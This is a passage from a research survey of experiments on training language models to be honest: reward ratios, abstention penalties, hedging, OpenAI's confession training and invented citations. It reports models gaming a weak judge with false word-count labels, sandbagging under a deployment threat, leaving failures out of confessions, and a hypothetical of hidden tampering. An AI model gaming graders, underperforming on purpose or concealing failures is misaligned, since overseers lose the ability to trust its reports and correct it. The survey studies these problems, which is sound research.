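Some runs that started with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the model's attempts got better. On Datalog problems with short proofs, all four runs at 0.95 fell at first, one to 6%, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. By the end, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1.

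To test whether improvement made the difference, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The average reward started out the same, but better attempts earned nothing extra. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed. Across nine pairs of runs below the threshold, matched in everything but the grader, five runs with a real check survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

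The "race" in the title is between attempts becoming good enough to be worthwhile and attempts becoming too rare to learn from. Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At 0.93, one of two runs survived. For longer proofs at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction in advance that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did.

To test whether collapsed models had lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones, the researchers fitted a probe to the starting model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. The probe still separated the two kinds of goal, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. So on this task the models had the information but gave the answer that training rewarded.

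### The pull of the correct programs

On code, both runs at a ratio of 1.25 first fell almost to zero, although attempts paid better than bluffs from the start. The correct functions in the training data explain this. CORRECT is the right answer for them, so training on them makes that verdict more likely, and some of the change spills over to buggy functions. A training step makes the model more honest when

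p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × (W_o c)/(W_t b).

Let h be the probability that the model calls a function buggy. Each function gets the weight h(1 − h), which is 0.25 when the verdict is a coin flip and almost 0 when the model always gives the same verdict. The terms are then:

- **p̃** is the success rate of attempts on buggy functions, averaged with these weights.
- **W_t and W_o** are the total weights of the buggy and the correct functions. They show how unsettled the model's verdicts still are on each kind.
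- **c** is the average reward that the model loses by calling a correct function buggy. On code it equals b.
- **s** is the spillover, meaning how far an update on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy functions. The researchers estimated it from the model's gradients.

For both code models, κ was about 1 before training, so attempts had to receive about twice as much reward as bluffs for honesty to rise immediately. As the model settles on CORRECT for the correct functions, W_o shrinks, and so does κ. If r in the opening example rose from 1 to 1.6, the ratio of attempt reward to bluff reward would be 1.4. That is too low for an immediate rise when κ is 1, so honesty would fall at first and recover later, provided enough attempts remained.

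The condition gives only the direction of a single small step and replaces the spillovers between individual functions with averages. The table shows where the code runs ended.

| Model | pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Before training | 66% | 80% |
| | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% |
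| Phi-3.5-mini | Before training | 65% | 74% |
| | 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| | 1.25 | 49% | 94% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% |

Spillover also works in the other direction. At a ratio of 3, both models recognized only about half of the correct functions as correct, because the reward for finding bugs had made them more likely to answer BUGGY for any function. The measured spillovers predicted that this would start at a ratio of about 2.2. The honesty measure doesn't capture this error, since a model that called every function buggy would score 100%. Averaged over correct and buggy functions, the coder's accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3, so even the best ratio improved it only a little.

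Training on only buggy functions doesn't solve the problem. In one such run at 1.25, the coder called 92% of the buggy functions buggy after 10 steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy.

The finding that no run above 1 collapsed also depends on when the runs stopped. The coder's run at 1.25 was at 1% honesty at step 60, so it would have counted as a collapse if it had ended there.

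### Generous pay followed by a cut

Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a ratio above 1, so that attempts improve and κ shrinks. The developer would cut r once the model's new success rate would keep the ratio above 1 at the lower value.

On Datalog with short proofs, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then for 100 steps at 0.95, with both ratios based on the original p. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% after the ratio dropped, without the deep dip seen in runs that started at 0.95.

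With longer proofs, the generous phase rewarded only verdicts with valid support, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then switched to rewards under which the ratio was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Three runs that had gone through the generous phase never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs without it fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

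The benefit looks real, but its practical value is uncertain. All three successful runs started from the same improved model, which had already had 200 extra training steps. On Datalog, a developer wouldn't need the schedule, because a program can check both verdicts, and models rewarded only for valid support stayed at least 90% honest. The schedule would be more useful for code, where nobody has such a check for CORRECT, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test it there. The generous phase would also have to stay below the ratio at which models start calling correct programs buggy.

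The models tested had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and every code result comes from a single run. It's unknown whether the same threshold would apply to a large model writing research reports.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The math task gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward gives the structure above, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The starting model was right 70% of the time, so the threshold is λ = 2.34.

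At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of the problems. At four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the penalty, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose above 75%, the point at which answering became worthwhile.

Abstaining on every problem raised the score, since answering every problem at the highest penalty would have earned about −2.1 per problem. Answering only the easy problems would have scored higher still. The grader applied its rule correctly, but training still settled on abstaining every time. A specification can therefore fail even when its highest-scoring behavior is honest.

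Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, traced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal to answer easy questions to penalties on hard ones. They trained the model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, requiring its first word to either refuse or signal that an answer would follow. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering 500 easy test questions fell from 1 to less than 0.01. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.

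The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If a is the probability of answering, the effects of the reward and the penalty on a are both proportional to a(1 − a). Training therefore barely pushes a model that almost never answers to answer more, even about things it knows. In the same way, it barely pushes a model towards a confidence number that the model hardly ever writes. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model almost never answered for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

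Ordinary GRPO adds another problem because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses is a wrong answer and the other seven are refusals, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. So when answers are rare, the model learns as if the penalty were 1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, even if the specified target is 90%.

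Models can nonetheless learn to abstain selectively, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) shows. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, letting it reason before it answered or wrote "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% and then returned to 10%, while the model kept abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

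On harder math problems, the Qwen3.5-4B model answered wrongly 11.4% of the time without a penalty for errors, 6.25% with a penalty of 1 and 2.75% with a penalty of 10. The smaller penalty lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. The larger one lowered it by about 26 points, which is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

The right reward for abstaining also differs between models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Granite-3.3-2B almost never abstained on medical multiple-choice questions when the reward for "I don't know" was −0.5, and always abstained when it was 0.3. Qwen3-4B abstained on 41% of the questions with a reward of 0.3. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce false answers, because the untrained model answered "I don't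 know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

### Ways to prevent total silence

Some methods tie the reward for abstaining to how often the model answers each question correctly. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often lead the model to abstain on every question. *TIAR* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining at 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Answering and abstaining still break even at a 50% success rate, but abstaining on an easy question is now penalized. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also lowers the reward for abstaining as the success rate rises, and subtracts a further penalty when abstention risks becoming the dominant response.

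Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change what training maximizes. With c as the payment for abstaining, their objective is

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the push back towards answering doesn't fade even when the model rarely answers. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the most cautious setting lowered the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, compared with training that rewarded only right answers. The share of right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. That loss is small compared with the drop in errors, but the model trained only for right answers got at most 21% right, so the cautious setting lost at least a seventh of the right answers.

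Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer to every question during training, rewarding calibrated confidence, and applying a confidence threshold only after training. They gave correctness twice the weight of the Brier penalty. The share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they used a probe to read confidence from the model's internals, so the experiment doesn't test confidence that a reader could see.

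Arora and colleagues, however, got more right answers at lower error rates by training models directly to abstain than by applying thresholds to RLCR's stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that direct training scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors carried a penalty. A likely reason is that RLCR models use only a few confidence values, so a threshold can't separate their answers finely. Requiring models to state their confidence seems less likely to lead them to abstain on every question, but so far it hasn't produced the best selective answers.

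### Where hedges fall in long answers

One can tell useful hedging from blanket hedging in a long answer by comparing how often the model hedges claims it is likely to get wrong with how often it hedges claims it knows. The two rates are about equal under blanket hedging.

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that allows this comparison. Each question asks for a paragraph that covers listed facts, such as a film's director, cast and release date. To find out what a model knows, the researchers also ask for each fact separately, five times, and count it as unknown if all five answers are wrong. GPT-4o then classifies each fact in the paragraph as right, wrong or hedged.

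They trained two small models to express doubt, first with supervised examples and then with DPO. The table compares the original models, prompted to express doubt, with versions trained on long answers. For Llama, it also includes a version trained on a mixture of long and short answers. The rates for known facts aren't in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures.

| Model | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts hedged | Hedges on unknown facts | Plain statements that are right |
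|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1% | 1% | 41% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixed training | 34% | 17% | 56% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, long answers | 41% | 17% | 60% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 2% | 2% | 47% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B, long answers | 38% | 18% | 60% | 53.3% |

About 38% of the facts were unknown to Llama, so about that share of randomly placed hedges would fall on unknown facts. In the original model, only 41% of hedges did. After training on long answers, 60% did, and the model hedged unknown facts more than twice as often as known ones. Training therefore made the hedges more informative and did not lead the model to hedge everything.

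Readers gain less than this suggests. The share of known facts that Llama stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. About two thirds of that drop came from extra hedging, and the rest came from unhedged errors. Someone who trusted only the unhedged statements would have been right less often than before training. Mixed training avoided that loss but didn't make unhedged statements noticeably more reliable.

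Other studies use different standards for a good hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to match its hedges to how consistently it makes the same claim across repeated samples. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, describe this method as improving hedges' calibration. But a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample would learn to state it without hedging. They also describe linguistic calibration, a 2024 measure that is closer to the purpose of an honesty specification because it is based on whether an answer helps its users make calibrated predictions of their own.

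None of these training experiments shows blanket hedging arising in free text. The clearest example in *UNCLE* came from a prompt. Yang and colleagues showed Llama ten questions, each with a confident and a hedged answer, and in short answers it then hedged 92% of the facts it didn't know and about 86% of those it did. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that a prompt praising caution made GPT-OSS-20B hedge more, without any training. The closest case among the training studies in earlier sections is the medical model that began to hedge when Chen, Zhang and Cai doubled the reward for supported claims, but they didn't report whether the claims it hedged were the weak ones.

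The training in *UNCLE* also did not directly test a grader that rewards doubt wherever it appears. Such a test would give every hedged claim a fixed reward, say 0.80, and every plain claim a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The best policy would hedge claims with less than an 80% chance of being right and state the others plainly. Spillover from the uncertain claims could still teach the model to hedge everything, just as it led the model in Che and colleagues' experiment to stop answering easy questions. This may depend on the grader, since many language-model judges mark down doubt and would push the model towards plain statements instead.

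## Training experiments that reward a separate report of the model's own failures

When one grader scores an answer for correctness, helpfulness and honesty together, a model may get a higher reward by concealing a failure than by admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about whether the answer did what it was supposed to do, and the reward for this output depends only on its honesty.

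### Two outputs with separate rewards

OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking in this way. Once the model has answered, a system message asks it for a report with three parts:

- every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one
- any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a coding test therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers used confession training 25% of the time and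 ordinary task training the rest.

The judge of the confession isn't told whether the answer really followed its instructions. This lets developers use the method on ordinary training tasks, where nobody has that information, but it also means the judge can be wrong.

Rewarding the confession separately doesn't make it fully independent of the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the answer, so it could in theory make the answers worse. Its own method puts the honest reporter in added weights that are switched off while the model answers. Developers would also undo the separation if they used confessions to train misbehavior away. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this would favor both models that behave and models that misbehave and lie about it.

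Merely giving the model a separate place to report problems may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used only a prompt, with no training, to get a self-report in the same output as the answer, and the report mirrored the answer.

### False word counts and a weak judge

In the most informative experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words.

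The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing the required number after each sentence, "(12)" after the first and "(18)" after the second, even when the true count was different. In the terms of the first section, the judge misapplied its requirement.

At the start of training, the judge that graded the answers detected around 50% of those with wrong word counts, according to Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers. That share then fell, while the share that the model admitted in its confessions rose to nearly 100%. OpenAI adds that the answers' accuracy improved according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger one.

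The letter from the chef shows both behaviors. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact word counts were hard and that it should approximate, but it labelled the sentences as if the counts were exact. In its confession, the model reported that the letter described the sport but did not meet the word counts, and it mentioned the labels.

A model that admitted failure after every answer would also reach 100% on the second curve. But Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the word counts were right, so the model was not admitting failure every time.

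But the experiment lacks an important control, a model trained on the same tasks without a reward for its confessions. Wu expects that such a model would have confessed much less accurately. One critic thinks its confessions might have improved anyway, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognizing it. Training against a weak judge didn't make the confessions dishonest, but without the control it's unclear how much of their improvement came from the confession reward.

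### Why admitting a failure can earn more

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge of the confessions, though they don't claim that the judge is impossible to fool.

Suppose an honest attempt at a coding problem has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can deny having cheated, which might again fool the judge 50% of the time, or admit it and point to the lines of code that cheat. Admitting it earns more if the judge accepts the admission more than 50% of the time.

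Suppose an accepted admission earns the same reward as an accepted denial. A model that has failed then earns more on average by admitting it, provided the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. This can be the case even if the judge makes many mistakes.

It plausibly held in the word-count task. The judge has to count the words in every sentence to check a denial, but only those in the first sentence to check an admission that it has 11 words. The false labels probably made denials more convincing as training went on, but admissions still became more common.

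Unlike the theorems about scoring rules, this argument gives no guarantee. Both a and d depend on the judge, the task and the kind of failure, so developers have to find out where the condition holds.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI tested the confession-trained model on tasks designed to bring out misbehavior, such as cheating, ignoring instructions and hallucinating. Averaged over these evaluations, the chance that the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%.

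The 4.4% rate of undisclosed failures is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. Quartz, a news site, described it as how often the model fails to confess when it breaks the rules, which would be a stronger result. For example, if a model breaks its instructions in 20% of its answers and fails to confess in 4.4% of all answers, it leaves 22% of its failures undisclosed.

The average can also be low even when one evaluation goes badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers in one evaluation and never confesses, while in another it misbehaves in 60% but fails to disclose this in only 3.8% of all its answers. The average rate of undisclosed misbehavior is then 4.4%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an outside summary of the research, reports that the model confessed to its misbehavior at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations, which implies that it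 confessed less than half the time in the other.

The same summary gives a breakdown for five evaluations of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so any rate calculated from them is uncertain. As reported, they imply that the model did not disclose about 7% of its hallucinations. If all the missing answers were undisclosed hallucinations, the share would be 16%.

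About a fifth of the confessions in the table were false alarms, which don't count towards the 4.4%. A model that confessed to a failure after every answer would lower that figure to zero, and its confessions would be as useless as blanket hedging.

### Failures that confessions missed

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't recognize its mistake. This is a serious limitation for an honesty specification, because readers most need a warning about errors the model doesn't detect. If a model mistakes a false date for a true one, it will report that it followed the instruction to be accurate.

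A model may be less likely to notice its mistakes when it is asked about them in the conversation where it made them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of code. When the code appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model had just written the code and rated it in a follow-up turn, as in a confession, the AUROC was 0.92, and ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code. They tested models as released, so confession training might narrow the gap.

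Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. They told a judge which misbehavior each evaluation tested for, and it sorted the confessions into five categories, from naming a failed instruction to denying the misbehavior. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed a specific instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved.

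The results got worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose. In this test, the model was told that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the confessions that counted as misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases, but the omission matters because a developer who reads only that some answers were wrong would probably suspect a lack of ability.

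In the discussion under their post, Barak and colleagues agree that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. They say that finding the reason usually takes an experiment, such as running the same prompt without the threat.

### A reproduction with a smaller model

An independent researcher tried to reproduce the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model had to write five sentences, alternating between 12 and 18 words. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, graded the answers. Over 100 training steps, the grader accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, while the confessions became more truthful.

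The reproduction differed from the original in two ways that limit what it can show. An accurate word-counting program graded the confessions, so the reproduction doesn't test whether confessions stay honest when the model can fool the judge. The researcher also couldn't get the model to discover the false labels by itself, and instead told it to write each sentence's word count in brackets. The model gave false counts in 95% of its answers before training and 81% afterwards.

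Only 3% to 10% of the 64 answers in each test were correct at any stage. One measure of honesty counted only the failed answers, so a model that always admitted failure would have scored perfectly on it. A second measure, which checked the model's claims about individual instructions, also improved, so the model probably learned more than to admit failure every time.

The researcher also tested prompts that discouraged the model from admitting failures. Its confessions stayed honest when the prompt said that failed answers would count against its score. But when the prompt told the model always to claim full compliance, it confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures, however long it had trained.

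Another test supports OpenAI's explanation for the missed failures. Several models without confession training made far fewer false claims of success when the prompt told them to number every word before writing the report, so at least on this task, many false reports came from failing to check. Larger models were more likely to check their counts without being told to.

### The confession has a grader too

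A model that learns to game the grader of its answers could also learn to game the grader of its confessions, and there are some signs of this. Wu reports that the training judge tended to prefer longer confessions and suggests that the model may have learned to write longer ones. More sentences give a judge more chances to find something that looks like an admission. On some evaluations, the model also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

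The model learned more than the training judge's quirks, because its confessions also improved under the judges used in the evaluations. The training judge received a general instruction to score the report's accuracy, while the evaluation judges looked for one specific misbehavior.

It is less clear that the model became more honest. The researchers looked for deliberate omissions in its confessions before training and found none, so training may just have made the confessions more thorough. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the method would work on a model that had learned to lie about its failures. A better test would start with a model that gives dishonest confessions and check whether training makes them honest.

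The weak-judge experiment is the best evidence against the objection, but it involved wrong word counts, which are easy to explain and check. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues describes a harder case, in which a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering truthfully, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands and marks the confession as inaccurate. In the notation above, a is 95% and d is 99.9%, so the model gets a higher expected reward by confessing to a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering.

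The commenter proposes a bonus that depends on the severity of the worst failure the model accurately confesses. If the judge makes mistakes, this bonus could also reward a model for exaggerating its failures.

Barak and colleagues reply that they are exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model and are adding a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of the report. In the commenter's example, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times as large as the reward the model loses when an admission is misunderstood. The model would also be penalized for only one in every thousand omissions, so it might rarely encounter the penalty during training.

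## Experiments on invented and padded citations

A grader that counts citations gives an invented reference the same credit as a real one. A model trained with such a grader could learn to make up sources whenever it has none. Language models do invent references, but perhaps only because they can't recall the real ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. The study is a preprint, and its predictions and main analysis were pre-registered (put on record before any model answered a question).

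### Well-known, obscure and nonexistent sources

The 900 questions cover three domains: US federal case law, academic literature and medical research. Each domain has 100 questions of each of these kinds:

- Well-known questions ask for sources that many other works cite.
- Obscure questions ask for sources that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to remember them.
- Unanswerable questions ask for work that doesn't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles to make sure of this.

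If models invent citations only because their memory fails, they should behave much the same when they can't recall an obscure paper as when they look for one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi predicted instead that post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, would increase invented citations most on obscure questions, where the incentive to invent them is strongest.

That prediction follows only weakly from the idea that graders reward invented citations. A grader that never checks whether sources exist gives an invented citation the same credit on every question, so models could just as well learn to invent citations on all of them.

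The main analysis uses twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, of three open models: Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. The four checkpoints of each model are the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the final release. A later analysis adds Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two versions of Qwen2.5-72B, for a total of fifteen checkpoints.

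Each of the twelve checkpoints answered every question from memory under four prompts. The first prompt was the question alone. The other three each added one thing to the question, either a request for at least two academic citations, a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, or a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than citing a wrong source. This produced 43,200 answers in total.

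### How the study identified invented citations

A language model extracted 40,840 citations from these answers, and a program confirmed 22% of them in databases of papers and court cases. A second language model searched the web for the rest. A real work cited with the wrong year still counted as real, but a real title with another work's authors counted as invented. An answer counted as containing invention if it had at least one invented citation, and answers without citations counted as clean.

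The database matches were unreliable. Naboulsi checked 20 of the supposedly confirmed citations by hand and found 8 were invented. The web-searching model then rechecked 6,852 of the confirmed citations, which moved 1,458 answers out of the clean group. The paper calls the analysis with this correction the corrected pipeline and the uncorrected one the registered pipeline. The figures below come from the corrected pipeline unless noted otherwise.

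These checks cover only whether a source exists. The study had a category for real works that don't support the claim, but the judge never used it.

### What changed with post-training

On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final models. With fifteen checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

The table covers all questions and prompts. The first number in each cell is the share of answers with any citation, and the second is the share with an invented one.

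| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% / 3% | 55% / 34% | 76% / 49% | 76% / 49% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% / 9% | 62% / 36% | 80% / 51% | 80% / 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% / 9% | 67% / 29% | 84% / 41% | 84% / 41% |

Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, where no grader scores the model's answers. Preference training with DPO added another 12 to 16 percentage points. This is evidence against preference training as the main cause, though it may have contributed.

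The models also cited far more often after post-training, which accounts for much of the increase. Among answers with citations, the share containing an invented one, calculated from the unrounded figures, was about 62% for OLMo 2's base model and 64% for its final version, and 48% for both versions of Tülu 3 70B. Only Tülu 3 8B clearly got worse, going from 44% to 66%. These comparisons are rough because the base models rarely cited anything, but they suggest that post-training mainly made the other two models cite more often, without much changing the share of citing answers that contained an invented citation.

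The predicted larger rise in invented citations on obscure questions didn't appear. With twelve checkpoints, each stage of post-training raised the odds of invention 1.09 times as much on obscure questions as on well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), but the design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83% and the ratio was 0.93, so the rise was, if anything, slightly smaller on obscure questions.

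### What changed when the prompt asked for citations

In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three original base models, it lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or 33.5 in the registered pipeline. The same weights answered both prompts, so the request must have caused the changes.

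When asked for sources, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, rather than becoming more careful. The exception was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like a post-trained model and went from 47.8% to 71.7%. With it included, the base models' average barely moved, and the two groups' changes differed by 41.5 points.

Asking for citations might also make answers longer, which leaves more room for invented sources. The prompt that asked for three detailed paragraphs tests this. The table shows estimates of how often the post-trained models invented sources, weighted slightly differently from the figures above.

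| Prompt | Corrected pipeline | Registered pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 34.3% | 31.8% |
| Three detailed paragraphs | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| At least two citations | 73.8% | 57.3% |

Asking for citations led to a rate of invented citations 28.4 points higher than asking for length did in the corrected pipeline, and 12.6 points higher in the registered one. The gap between the pipelines is large because answers to the citation prompt relied most on the faulty database matches.

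Some of the remaining effect arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. Answers to the citation prompt averaged 1.48 citations, compared with 0.97 for the length prompt. If half of all citations are invented, independently of each other, an answer with one citation has a 50% chance of containing an invented one, and an answer with two has a 75% chance. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, adjusting for the number of citations shrank the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models from 6.75 to 2.28. That adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of citation count from other effects, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives.

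The results on well-known questions may be the most worrying for someone writing an honesty specification. Real sources for these questions were easy to find, yet asking for citations raised invention from 16% to 45% across all twelve checkpoints. Telling the models instead that uncertainty was acceptable lowered invention from 16% to 11%, and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable questions. The study didn't test the two instructions together, so it's unknown how much permitting uncertainty would help when a specification also demands citations.

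### A preference model that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that doesn't check sources would favor the post-trained models. The grader was a simple preference model trained on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 models, half of them from post-trained versions. Its four inputs were the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the journals or other venues looked. It then compared 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final model.

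The preference model rated the final model's answer higher 85.8% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewarded the number of citations and hardly anything else.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second is based on very little data. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, presumably because most had no citations to compare. The preference model favored the final model in 38 of the other 48. Format and plausible names could therefore matter quite a lot when both answers cite something.

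The 85.8% is also limited evidence about real graders, because the training data apparently contained no human ratings. The preference model therefore learned what distinguishes post-trained answers from base ones, not what people reward. The result shows that counting citations would favor the models that invent more of them, but not whether the graders used to train these models did count citations.

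### Instruction-following as a rival explanation

Post-trained models are better at following instructions. A model that tries to obey a request for two citations, but can't look anything up, will invent them even if no grader ever rewarded invention. The length prompt rules out long answers as the whole explanation, but obedience could still explain the result. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven".

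A probe trained on the activations of Tülu 3 8B separated invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on questions it hadn't seen, but a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. So the model's activations contain some sign of which citations are invented, but this doesn't show that the model could use this information to stop inventing them.

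The absolute rates are uncertain. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to check the judge. In a sample of 150, the judge caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of those it called invented really were. The share of citations it called invented also rose from 37% to 49% during the study, for reasons Naboulsi couldn't establish. This shift showed no sign of favoring any stage of post-training, so the comparisons between stages are more reliable than the absolute rates. All the models tested were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger commercial models or to models that can search.

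Naboulsi says that determining the cause would require changing the reward during training. One could train three copies of a single fine-tuned model on the same prompts, each with a different grader. The first grader would ignore citations, the second would credit every citation, and the third would credit only citations that exist. If crediting citations without checking them causes invention, the second copy should invent more citations than the other two. If obedience is the cause, all three should invent citations about equally often, provided they follow other instructions equally well.

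Most of the rise came before DPO, so the example answers need a separate test. Researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same example answers, except that one set would contain only verified citations and the other would include invented ones.

### Whether readers prefer more citations

The reward explanation also depends on graders favoring citations without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference among visitors to a public website. Each visitor asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes and estimated how they related to features of the answers.

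Answers with more citations did better, with a coefficient of 0.209. On the study's normalized scale, an answer one unit ahead in citations would win an otherwise even contest about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so visitors seem to have rewarded both about equally. But the "irrelevant" group included citations to pages on related topics and citations for claims that went only slightly beyond their source, and a casual reader would easily miss these mismatches. The study is also correlational, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no statistically significant preference for more citations among conversations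 in which both answers cited news sources, although length still mattered.

Researchers judging answers in their own fields were less influenced by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), 102 of them cast 20,832 votes on answers to scientific questions, and the number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by almost the same amount (−0.154). Besides being experts, these voters had an hour of training, and both models in each pair worked from the same retrieved papers.

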